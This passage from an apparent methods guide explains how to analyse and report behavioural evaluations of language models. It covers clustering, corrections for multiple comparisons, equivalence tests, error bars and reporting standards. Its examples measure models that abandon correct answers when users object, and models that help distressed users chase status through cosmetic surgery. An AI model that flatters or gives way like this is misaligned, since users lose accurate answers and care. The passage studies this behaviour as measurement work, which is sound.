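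Ranking models implies a comparison between every pair. *evalci* reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models, which form 36 pairs. After a Holm correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The analysis was unpaired because the answers to individual questions were not public, and a paired analysis could easily have made all three gaps significant.

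Correction also makes real differences harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as simulated survey respondents, compared 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, the detectable gap was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correction for all pairs. In the fictional test, the same correction would raise the detectable gap from 5.3 points to 9.1. Detecting a 5.3-point gap would then take nearly three times as many scenarios, so it helps to decide in advance which few comparisons matter.

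### Cheap reruns and preregistration

Correction works only if the evaluator counts every comparison, including unreported ones. Evaluators can easily rerun a language model until a difference looks significant. If A and B gave way equally often, one run would have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, but 14 runs with fresh scenarios would have a 51% chance of showing at least one. Trying 14 templates and reporting the most striking result creates a similar problem, as does adding scenarios until the p-value drops below 0.05. Checking the p-value after each of five equal batches raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

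Lin recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, design and analysis before collecting the data. They name one or a few main comparisons, apply the Holm correction if there is more than one, and label everything else as exploratory. If the exploratory tests form a fixed list, researchers can control the false discovery rate. Otherwise, they report estimates and intervals without claiming significance. Lin also asks them to disclose every outcome, condition and model they tested, including prompts they abandoned during development.

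The plan should also specify when data collection will stop. The evaluator can fix the number of scenarios or, as Lin suggests for repeated runs, continue until the confidence interval reaches a chosen width. Stopping at a chosen width is much safer than stopping at a significant p-value, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on which model is ahead.

Lin proposes registering one plan for developing and checking the prompts, and a second for the main comparison once the prompts are final. This addresses evaluators' frequent objection that they can't write a fixed plan before they know which prompts work. For the fictional test, the evaluator could try out templates on a separate set of practice scenarios and use those results to estimate the variances. In the second plan, the evaluator would name the rate of giving way as the main outcome, the paired difference between A and B as the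 main comparison, and 178 new scenarios as the sample size. The evaluator could still depart from this plan, but would have to explain the change and report the original analysis alongside the new one.

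## Interpreting chi-square tests on thousands of responses

Many evaluators skip the pairing, put every response from both models into one table of counts and run a chi-square test. For the fictional test, the table looks like this:

| | Gives way | Keeps its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 480 | 1,520 | 2,000 |
| Model B | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

The test compares these counts with the ones to expect if both models behaved alike. The overall rate of giving way is 22%, so each model would give way 440 times and keep its answer 1,560 times. Every cell is 40 responses away from its expected count. The chi-square statistic squares each of these gaps, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

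40²/440 + 40²/1,560 + 40²/440 + 40²/1,560 = 9.3

If the models had the same true rate and all 4,000 responses were independent, a statistic this large would occur in about 0.2% of studies, so p = 0.002. For a table with two rows and two columns, any statistic above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05. Larger tables have higher cutoffs.

The statistic depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample. Cramér's V is an effect size that removes the influence of the sample. *Consumer Research with Projective Techniques* (2024) gives the formula, in which N is the total count:

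V = √( chi-square / (N × the smaller of rows − 1 and columns − 1) )

V is 0 when the rows have identical percentages. In a table with two columns, it is 1 when the row determines the column. Here V is √(9.3/4,000), or 0.05, which indicates a weak association.

### How the statistic grows with the sample

If the percentages in a table stay the same, the chi-square statistic grows in proportion to the sample size. Doubling every count doubles the difference between the observed and expected counts in each cell, so the squared difference quadruples. The statistic divides each squared difference by the expected count, which also doubles, and adds up the results, so the total doubles.

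| Responses per model, at 24% and 20% | Chi-square | p-value | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 9.3 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 46.6 | 0.000000000009 | 0.05 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, the chi-square statistic equals N × V², where N is the total number of responses and V is Cramér's V. An association is therefore significant at the 0.05 level once N reaches about 3.84/V². That takes about 1,540 responses for a V of 0.05, and about 38,400 for a V of 0.01, which could mean rates of 49.5% and 50.5%. Two different models almost never have exactly the same rate, so a large enough sample will produce a significant result for nearly any pair.

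### Two separate problems

People often conflate two problems with different causes when they describe the result above by saying that chi-square tests "don't work" on large samples.

A chi-square test on thousands of responses can detect a real difference that is too small to matter. The test is working correctly in this case. Related responses, however, make the test give significant results too often, even when the models don't differ at all. The table shows how often an ordinary chi-square test would give p < 0.05 in three situations. The average rate is 22%. In the last column, each model faces its own 100 scenarios, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

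| Responses per model | Equal rates, independent responses | Rates 1 point apart, independent responses | Equal rates, 100 scenarios per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 12% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 5% | over 99% | 93% |

When there is no real difference between the models, the false positive rate stays at 5% for independent responses at any sample size, but climbs toward 100% as more responses are collected from the same 100 scenarios. In the fictional test, both models face the same scenarios and tend to give way in the same ones, which lowers the false positive rate from 55% to about 18%, still more than three times the intended 5%.

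An effect size helps with the first problem but not the second, because V depends only on the percentages and would be 0.05 whether the 4,000 responses came from 4,000 scenarios or from ten.

### The Rao–Scott correction

In 1981, the survey statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott worked out how clustering distorts the chi-square statistic. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) explains that the false positive rate rises with the design effect and that Rao and Scott's first-order correction divides the statistic by the average design effect before comparing it with the usual cutoff. Stata and other survey software apply a Rao–Scott correction by default.

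The fictional test has a design effect of 10.5, so the corrected statistic is 9.3/10.5, or about 0.9, with a p-value of about 0.35. The apparently strong evidence of a difference almost disappears after the correction.

A two-by-two table involves only one design effect. Larger tables involve several, so dividing the chi-square statistic by their average is an approximation. A second-order correction is more accurate but requires the estimated variances and covariances of all the proportions.

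In 1992, Rao and Scott published a version of the chi-square test for clustered yes-or-no data that works with any standard statistics program. The analyst divides each group's counts by that group's design effect, then runs the ordinary test. Model A's 480 out of 2,000 becomes about 46 out of 190, and Model B's 400 becomes about 38 out of 190. The effective sample size for each model is 190.

The Rao–Scott correction, which here divides by 10.5, treats A and B as if they had faced different scenarios, so its p-value matches the one from the unpaired comparison. Because A and B faced the same scenarios, the right divisor for the difference between them is only about 2.1. This gives a statistic of 4.4 and a p-value of 0.04, in agreement with the paired analysis. The correction is therefore best for comparing groups of prompts, where each prompt belongs to only one group.

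*Who Gets Named* corrected its tests for design effects. In response to buyers' questions about estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, models named an individual in 35.4% of responses about real estate and 9.1% of those about insurance. After correction for a design effect of 5.41, the p-value was still 0.00000006. The study also compared nine English questions with their translations. The models named someone in 66 of 180 responses in English and 28 of 180 in the local language. A test that treated all 360 responses as independent gave p = 0.000007, but correcting for a design effect of 6.49 raised this to 0.074. A permutation test on the nine pairs gave a similar p-value of 0.095.

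Another option is to use the ordinary chi-square test for exploration and base the conclusions on a different method. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) did this because its models had evaluated the same headlines repeatedly. It drew its main conclusions from a regression, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole headlines.

### When a real difference is irrelevant

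Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, studied a real difference that no user would care about. They asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, writing his name as either "RA Fisher" or "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 responses to each version, the model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% of the time with them. The p-value was practically zero.

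Dependence is not the explanation here, because each response was a fresh draw from the same prompt and the claim concerned only those two prompts. The huge sample isn't the explanation either. The gap of almost 8 points corresponds to a V of 0.14, and at these rates about 105 responses per version would have been enough for p < 0.05. The difficulty is that "the two prompts have exactly the same rate" was never a useful hypothesis. (The dots may not be the only cause of the gap. The paper's main text gives both questions the same ending, but a figure caption has the second one asking whether Fisher was "a great man".)

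Acharyya and colleagues propose a four-step test of a more useful hypothesis, that the new prompt's rate falls within the range that equivalent wordings produce.

1. The user lists wordings that should count as equivalent. For the Fisher question, these included different titles, ways of writing the name, and "biostatistician" in place of "statistician".
2. A pilot estimates the range of rates across these wordings. Here it used 20 wordings with 50 responses each.
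3. An algorithm chooses how many wordings to sample, how many responses to collect for each, and a threshold. It picks the combination with the best estimated power among those that keep false positives under control.
4. The test finds the sampled wording whose rate is closest to the new prompt's rate. It reports a difference only if the distance between them exceeds the threshold.

In one run with a budget of 5 million responses, the pilot estimated the range as 90% to 100%. The algorithm chose 26 wordings and a threshold of 8.5 points, so a new prompt counted as different only if its rate was more than 8.5 points away from all 26. The test greatly reduced the unwanted positives from adding dots. It could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with a large enough budget, the subtler change to "geneticist".

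The smallest budget that guaranteed the method a false positive rate of 10% was 2 million responses. The experiment took only about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost only around $200 because the model was small and gave one-word answers. The guarantee also assumes that the equivalent wordings' rates are spread evenly across their range, and the measured rates were not. The user's list of equivalent wordings matters even more, since a broader list makes it harder for any new prompt to count as different. For most evaluations, it is cheaper to apply the same idea by running several equivalent templates and checking whether the new prompt's rate stands out from theirs.

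### A large statistic with a small effect

Larsen's study of refusals shows that a highly significant result can have a very small effect size. The Friedman test for an effect of temperature on the stability of verdicts gave a statistic of 396.81, far above the chi-square cutoff of 7.8 for four temperatures. The matching effect size, Kendall's W, was 0.038 on a scale from 0, when the rankings show no consistent pattern, to 1, when every prompt ranks the temperatures identically.

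The two figures are consistent because W is the statistic divided by the number of rankings and by one less than the number of temperatures. The reported values imply about 3,500 rankings, one for each of the 876 prompts in each of four models. Different models' rankings of the same prompt are probably related, but this dependence can't explain the result. Even if the four models' rankings were identical, the statistic would fall only to about 99, and its p-value would still be below 10⁻²⁰.

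Temperature therefore affects stability, but whether the effect matters depends on its size. From temperature 0 to temperature 1, average agreement with a prompt's most common verdict fell by 3.5 points, with an interval of 3.1 to 3.9. W is so low partly because roughly three quarters of the prompts got the same verdict in all 20 responses, which leaves nothing to rank. The effect is concentrated in the other prompts, and for one model the share of prompts that flipped rose more than fourfold over the same temperature range. A small average effect can therefore include a large effect on borderline requests.

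### A large effect from three prompts

A large effect size does not guarantee that a finding applies widely. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) wrote three short conversations in which a distressed user asks for help gaining status through a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss and cosmetic surgery. Three commercial models each answered every conversation 100 times at temperature 0. Lee recorded whether each response helped the user pursue the request.

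| Conversation | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 | Chi-square | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury item | 0% | 74% | 98% | 213.34 | 0.84 |
| Famous partner | 0% | 100% | 98% | 291.27 | 0.99 |
| Weight loss and surgery | 0% | 100% | 100% | 300.00 | 1.00 |

The p-value for the third conversation is below 10⁻⁶⁵. It is that small mostly because Lee ran each conversation 100 times. With the same percentages, ten runs per model would have given a p-value of 0.0000003, and a thousand would have given about 10⁻⁶⁵¹. More runs of this conversation would not provide any more information about a fourth one.

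The results are convincing evidence that the models behaved differently in these three conversations. Lee also takes Claude's consistency over 300 sessions as confirmation of a systematic threshold in the model's design. For that claim, the independent unit is the conversation, and there are only three. A sign test on three conversations that all favor the same model gives a p-value of 0.25, and even this overstates the evidence, since the first two user messages were the same in all three. The choice of conversation also affects the result, since GPT's rate was 74% in one conversation and 100% in the other two.

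Effect sizes can become meaningless when they are calculated from the wrong unit of analysis. Cohen's d is a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared the average scores from three runs of each condition and got values of d above 30, because repeated runs on the same problems gave almost identical averages and therefore a tiny standard deviation. The paper warns against reading these values as ordinary effect sizes and suggests a paired test on the 5,000 individual problems instead.

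### Reporting the size of a difference

For two rates, the clearest effect size is usually the gap in percentage points with its confidence interval. Cramér's V is more useful for tables with many rows or columns, where no single gap summarizes the result, and for automatic checks on very large samples. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that checks whether one online experiment has changed who enters another. With millions of users, a chi-square test alone would flag trivial imbalances, so the system also requires V to be large enough. In one flagged case, 96% of the users in one group never entered the second experiment, compared with 79% in the other, and V was 0.262.

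Cramér's V can badly understate differences in rare behaviors. When two models give equal numbers of responses and their rates average 50%, a V of 0.05 means a gap of 5 points, such as 47.5% and 52.5%. When the rates average 1%, the same V means about 0.5% and 1.5%, a threefold difference. At that average, V can't exceed about 0.1 even if one model never shows the behavior. The usual rule of thumb calls 0.1 a small effect, so an evaluator who dismissed every V below 0.1 would dismiss almost any difference in a behavior this rare, even a dangerous one.

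As when planning a sample size, the evaluator should choose the smallest difference that matters before seeing the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, call this the smallest effect size of interest and illustrate it with a made-up trial of a reading app. The school district decides in advance that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations isn't worth paying for. A trial with 100 pupils per group finds a gain of 0.30, and one with 10,000 per group finds a gain of 0.03. Both results have a p-value of 0.034. The 95% interval from the small trial runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the app might or might not be worth buying. The interval from the large trial runs from about 0.002 to 0.058, which rules out a worthwhile gain.

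### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models behave alike, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is smaller than a chosen margin. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, against a difference as large as the margin. In practice, the analyst checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% false positive rate.

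Suppose the evaluator had decided in advance that a gap of less than 5 points between A and B wouldn't matter. The paired 90% interval for the gap is 0.9 to 7.1 points. It excludes zero, so A very probably gives way more often than B, but it includes values both below and above 5, so it's unclear whether the difference is large enough to matter. With the same standard error and an observed gap of 1 point, the interval would be −2.1 to 4.1, and the models would count as equivalent.

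*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) measured how far Google's Gemma 4-e4b favored the first of two documents that recommended different answers. Fitch treated a shift of less than 0.15 in the log odds, or about 16% in the odds, as trivial. An equivalence test failed to show equivalence in any of ten conditions. In eight of them, the whole 90% interval lay beyond the margin, so the preference was larger than trivial. In the other two, the interval crossed the margin, so the result was inconclusive. All ten intervals came from only 13 word pairs, so they may be somewhat too narrow.

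The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight models with similarly high scores for "fidelity deviation", where a higher score means lower fidelity. The justification was that these models differed from the high-fidelity group by 30 to 48 points, so a gap of 5 would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The study also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points and used the 62 questions as the unit of analysis.

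An equivalence test is only meaningful if the margin is chosen before seeing the data, since any dataset passes with a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin at which each of its results would have passed, but describes these margins as bounds on the effect rather than findings of equivalence. One margin was so wide that the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

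Showing that two models are equivalent within a given margin takes at least as much data as detecting a difference of that size. If A and B had the same true rate of giving way, the evaluator would need about 195 scenarios with 20 responses each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 4 points, and about 780 scenarios for a margin of 2 points. If the true gap is close to the margin, the test would need more data than is practical to collect.

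For one response per item, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates the sample size from how often two models disagree, but its formula gives samples that are too small. If the models disagree on 10% of items and the margin is 2 percentage points, the formula gives 1,546 items for 80% power. Both one-sided tests must succeed, which would happen only about 60% of the time with that many items. Reaching 80% power requires about 2,140 items.

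### Why p-values are still useful

Some statisticians would go further and drop significance testing. Patra and Jha recount that a 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* advised researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". In 2021, a task force of the American Statistical Association replied that p-values and significance tests make conclusions more rigorous when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

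The evidence from language models mostly supports the task force. In the fictional test, the misleading p-value of 0.002 came from treating the response as the unit of analysis. The chi-square test itself would have been valid with one response per scenario and separate scenarios for each model. With the scenario as the unit, the paired p-value of 0.04 is a reasonable warning that the true gap could be much smaller than the observed 4 points.

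An effect size without a p-value or an interval can also mislead. In *Who Gets Named*, the models named an individual more than twice as often in English as in translation, a 21-point gap. The corrected p-value was 0.074, so nine pairs of questions were too few to establish the difference.

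## Reporting an evaluation and judging a published one

A reader can repeat these calculations only if the evaluator publishes the numbers they require, and most published work omits some of them. The best evidence on current practice comes from Bean and colleagues, who found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed papers that didn't present a benchmark of language models, which left 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

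The 16.0% is less precise than it looks. Two reviewers coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means they agreed about 76% of the time. If agreement on the statistics question was that low, the true share could be about 3%, assuming reviewers erred equally often in both directions, or over 60%, assuming every error was an overlooked test. Agreement on that question was probably much better, because spotting an error bar takes less judgment than answering most of the other questions, such as whether a definition is contested.

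At most 16.0% of the papers ran statistical tests, because the figure includes papers that gave only error bars. People also tend to lose this distinction by shortening the finding to "16% ran statistical tests". Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review excluded tests that companies release without peer review, so it is weak evidence about behavioral evaluations in particular.

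A reported measure of uncertainty may also leave out variation between items. Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and credit the GSM8K paper with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. If every run uses the same questions, that standard deviation contains no between-item variance. In the fictional test, it could be used to calculate the 0.7-point standard error for these 100 scenarios, but not the 3.1-point standard error for scenarios of this kind.

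### Error bars in developers' reports

AI companies publish many of their safety evaluation results in system cards or model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that many companies frequently omit key quantitative details from these evaluations. When developers do draw error bars, readers often can't tell what the bars show. Arawjo gives several examples from capability benchmarks in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

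| Publisher | What its error bars show |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One standard error each way |
| Scale AI | An unlabeled plus-or-minus figure, called a "range" on the full leaderboard |
| Anthropic | "bootstrap sampling within problems", with no confidence level |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labeled in only two views of the data |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, clearly labeled |

Arawjo collected these examples informally, so they don't show how common each practice is. METR's report was the only one he had come across that used 95% intervals.

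Arawjo objects that Anthropic's label could mean either a standard error or a confidence interval. The phrase "within problems" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic resampled only the repeated attempts at each problem, the error bars would leave out differences between problems and would apply only to the problems tested. If it resampled whole problems, the bars would also apply to similar problems. For the fictional test, the standard error is 0.7 points under the first reading and 3.1 points under the second.

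A reader can compute a confidence interval from the counts in a published evaluation. The Claude 2 model card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 0.5% to 3.1%.

### Why 95% intervals make better error bars

Arawjo argues that readers see differences that aren't there because they treat an error bar of one standard error each way as almost certain to contain the true value, when its coverage is only about 68%. If two models have equal standard errors and were tested on different items, these bars stop overlapping at a p-value of about 0.16, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

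Judging a difference by whether two 95% intervals overlap has the opposite fault of being too strict. Benchmarks are imperfect measures of what they are meant to test, and Arawjo thinks this justifies the extra caution. That is a weak reason, because a poorly chosen set of scenarios can mislead by any amount and in either direction. It is better to draw 95% intervals for the individual rates and also report a paired interval for each difference that matters.

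Labeling an error bar matters more than choosing which kind to show. If a report gives model A's rate as "24% ± 3.1" without a label, the 95% interval could be 18% to 30% (if 3.1 is the standard error) or 21% to 27% (if 3.1 is the interval's half-width). A reader who guesses wrong misjudges the effective sample size by a factor of almost four. Arawjo agrees that developers should report standard errors too, and standard errors are useful in a table because readers can use them in further calculations.

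Arawjo also proposes replacing sharp-ended bars with ones that fade. The bar is solid across the 95% interval, drops to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and almost disappears at the ends of the 99.9% interval. He bases the idea on experiments by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher, who found in 2014 that people drew more accurate conclusions from fading plots than from bar charts with error bars. Their plots faded by a different rule, so the experiments support his version only indirectly.

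### Three proposed standards

Three recent documents set out what evaluators should do or report. The first is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. In July, other institutes were still citing the initial draft. NIST has since issued a separate draft on testing how much AI helps people perform a task, with comments open until February 22, 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; "SI" is the US government's current term for AI). NIST AI 800-3, which includes mixed models, is a set of statistical methods rather than a reporting standard.

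The second document, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it was completed in July and was the Network's first such guidance.

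McCaslin and colleagues wrote the third, called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and most have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria.

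| | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network document | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Consider variation from both responses and test items | Give standard errors or intervals; use power analysis where possible | Give a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level for any interval; state the number of runs for full credit |
| Settings | Document the settings of the test | Record temperature, reasoning effort, provider and safeguards | State the model version and active safeguards; give temperature and token limits for full credit |
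| Prompts | Consider how sensitive results are to wording | Tune prompts on separate items and record every change | Describe how the model was prompted; explain the design of the prompts for full credit |
| Claims | Qualify claims | Outside its scope | State conclusions, what would disprove them and whether these conditions were registered in advance |

None of the three is binding. The closest thing to a legal requirement is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign as a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements are broad and don't specify how many times to run a prompt or which standard error to report.

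### Where the standards fall short for behavioral tests

All three documents concentrate on capabilities. The Network explicitly excludes refusal testing and "propensity evaluations", its term for tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the advice on settings and graders also applies to behavioral tests, but the advice on prompts needs care. In a capability test, the evaluator may reasonably adjust the prompt until the model does its best. If the evaluator adjusted the user's objection until model A gave way more often, the target quantity would change from how A responds to an ordinary objection to how A responds to one chosen to make it give way.

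The Network's suggested split of the data would also make a small behavioral test less precise. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using 70% to 80% of items to tune the prompts and keeping the rest for the final result. With only 25 of the fictional test's 100 scenarios left for the final result, the standard error for model A would double from 3.1 to 6.2 points. The Network says that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentage. For a test with one fixed template, a handful of practice scenarios may be enough.

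STREAM requires an uncertainty measure but doesn't specify which sources of error it should include. One of its example answers reports a score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives what appears to be the standard deviation across runs for the same score, 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of 10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.1 points, close to the interval's half-width of 5.2. The interval therefore seems to include only variation between runs. A company could copy this example and earn full credit without reporting how much the score might change on similar questions.

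NIST's draft is clearer on this point. According to researchers at Princeton University, it names two sources of variation that add together: the random sampling of responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also warns that an analysis may not account for other sources, such as prompt format.

The Princeton researchers mainly criticize the draft for treating repeated runs as optional, a matter of balancing cost against uncertainty. They want NIST to require several runs of each task and to make reliability a goal of evaluation alongside capability. They also want evaluators to reword prompts systematically and to report how much results vary between runs of the same task and how severe the worst failures are. In their tests of models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly, so a rising average score doesn't guarantee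 more consistent behavior.

The case for mandatory repetition is strong for claims about consistency, which a single run can't measure, but weaker for claims about an average rate, because new scenarios usually improve that estimate more than extra runs do. A standard could therefore require repeated runs only for claims about single prompts or consistency. Reporting severity is a good idea for either kind of claim, because a 1% failure rate could mean a few badly formatted answers or a few deleted databases.

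### What the software leaves to the user

Software can do most of the arithmetic, but the evaluator still has to specify which observations are independent. *evalci* takes a table with columns for the item, the model and the score, plus an optional column that numbers repeated responses. Its basic interval function offers Wilson and exact intervals, which assume independent yes-or-no scores. If the evaluator passed all 2,000 of model A's responses to this function, the Wilson interval would be 22.2% to 25.9%. The evaluator has to know to use a separate function instead, which resamples whole clusters and would give roughly 18% to 30%.

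The comparison tools raise the same issue. The evaluator could average the 20 responses to each scenario and give *evalci* the 100 pairs of averages for a paired permutation test. For planning, the library's quick formula assumes the two models face different scenarios, so it gives about 1,680 single-response scenarios per model to detect the gap between 24% and 20%. A paired analysis needs 976. A slower simulation option accounts for scenarios that are hard for both models.

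Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs evaluations and logs the results. Its "epochs" setting sets how many times each item is run. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain a collection of more than 70 evaluations for Inspect, use pilot data to choose the number of epochs and compare models with either a paired or an unpaired analysis. They provide both calculations in notebooks separate from the framework.

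Their experience also shows why a report should include settings. To check a new version of a published test, volunteers run a model on it and investigate if the score differs from the original by more than 5%. Such discrepancies are fairly common, and Abbas and colleagues attribute them to authors who didn't publish details such as the temperature. Chance may also explain some of them, because volunteers often run only a random subset of items to save money. With 100 items and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so a perfect copy would fall outside a five-point tolerance about a third of the time.

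*evalci* can print a one-line result with the gap between two models, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items. Most papers provide less than that, but the line still leaves out the wording, the grader and the settings, which no software can infer from a table of scores.

### What to report

A report on a behavioral evaluation should let a reader work out what the rate describes and how far it might be off. The following list covers the essentials:

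- the behavior, the rule for grading it, and the scenarios and users the rate is meant to describe
- the number of scenarios, templates and responses per prompt, with the source of the scenarios and any groups of related ones
- an example prompt and response, and the full text of the templates
- the exact model version, provider, test dates, temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt and any active content filters
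- the grader, its instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model, with the number of human labels behind them
- each rate with a 95% interval, and a statement of which sources of error the interval includes
- a paired interval for each difference between models, with the smallest difference that matters
- every comparison the evaluator made, and which ones the evaluator planned in advance
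- the number of responses that were invalid, blocked or left out, and how the analysis treated them

The evaluator should also publish the score of every response, with a number identifying its scenario and template. Readers can then compare two models on the same scenarios, adjust for clustering or apply a different grading threshold. Publishing the prompts can be harmful if they concern weapons, and future models may be trained on them. Publishing only the scores and identifying numbers avoids most of this problem because they don't reveal the prompts' text. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the report.

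Many evaluators would summarize the fictional test in one sentence: "Model A is more sycophantic than model B (24% vs. 20%, n = 4,000, p = 0.002)." A better results paragraph would be:

> Models A and B each gave 20 responses, at default settings, to each of 100 scenarios in which a user disputes a correct answer. Model A gave way in 24% of responses (95% interval 17.9% to 30.1%) and model B in 20% (14.3% to 25.7%). The paired difference was 4.0 percentage points (0.3 to 7.7, p = 0.04). These intervals treat the scenario as the independent unit and apply to new scenarios of the same kind. They do not include grading error, and they do not cover other wordings of the objection, because every scenario used the same template. The test had no control condition, so some changes of answer may have been unrelated to the objection. Model A probably gives way more often than model B under this wording,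 but the gap could be above or below the 5 points chosen in advance as the smallest that matters.

### Checking a published result

Readers usually have to work with much less than this. Four steps are often enough to tell which claims a published result can support:

1. Count the independent units. For a claim about a named model, this is usually the number of scenarios, or the number of templates or source texts if the scenarios fall into a few families.
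2. Find the target quantity. Check whether the claim concerns these prompts, prompts of this kind or real users, and whether the test measured the model alone or a product with filters.
3. Recompute a rough interval from the rate and the number of units.
4. Compare each claim with that interval, and drop or narrow the ones it doesn't support.

For the third step, a reader who knows nothing about the intraclass correlation can use

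rate ± 2 × √( rate × (1 − rate) / number of independent units )

This treats all the responses to a scenario as one, so the interval tends to be too wide. For model A, it is about 15% to 33% instead of the correct 18% to 30%. A Wilson interval is better when there are few units or the rate is near 0% or 100%.

Multiplying the same square root by 1.4, as a precaution, gives a rough standard error for the gap between two models. In the fictional test, that error is about 6 points, so a reader who saw only the two rates couldn't tell whether A and B differ. A reader could tell from the evaluator's paired analysis, which is a good reason to publish it.

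RefusalBench is a useful exercise because its totals are simple. Weidener and colleagues sent 15 harmful biology requests to 19 models, repeating each request five times per model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 34 of 75 times (45%), while GPT-5.5 and six other models refused every time.

For a claim about harmful biology requests, the independent units are the 15 requests. With so few, the standard error should be multiplied by 2.14, from the t distribution, instead of 2. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite depends on how consistently the model responds to each request.

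| Assumption | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All 75 responses are independent | 34% to 57% |
| 15 requests, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 | 24% to 67% |
| 15 requests, each refused almost always or almost never | 18% to 73% |

The claim that this model often fails to refuse such requests holds under all three assumptions, but the claim that it refuses "about half" of them does not, because the true refusal rate could be a quarter or two thirds under either of the last two.

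The perfect scores need the same caution. With 75 refusals out of 75, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failing to refuse is about 4% for the 15 requests tested. For new requests of this kind, it is 18% if we assume nothing about how the risk varies across requests. The quantity being estimated also differs between models, because the results for the four Claude models describe Anthropic's service with its content filter.

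There is strong evidence for GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, even without the scores for each request. Gemini failed to refuse 41 times. Each request accounts for at most five of those failures, so at least nine requests were involved, and GPT-5.5 refused those requests every time. A sign test on nine requests that all favor one model gives a p-value of 0.004, and more than nine would make it smaller.

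That is strong evidence if a reader planned this comparison from the start. If the reader picked it out of the 171 possible pairs of models, the Holm procedure requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0003, which would take at least 13 requests in GPT-5.5's favor. A reader can't tell from the totals whether there were that many. The totals are even less useful for ranking models with similar scores, since a difference of five refusals could come from a single request.
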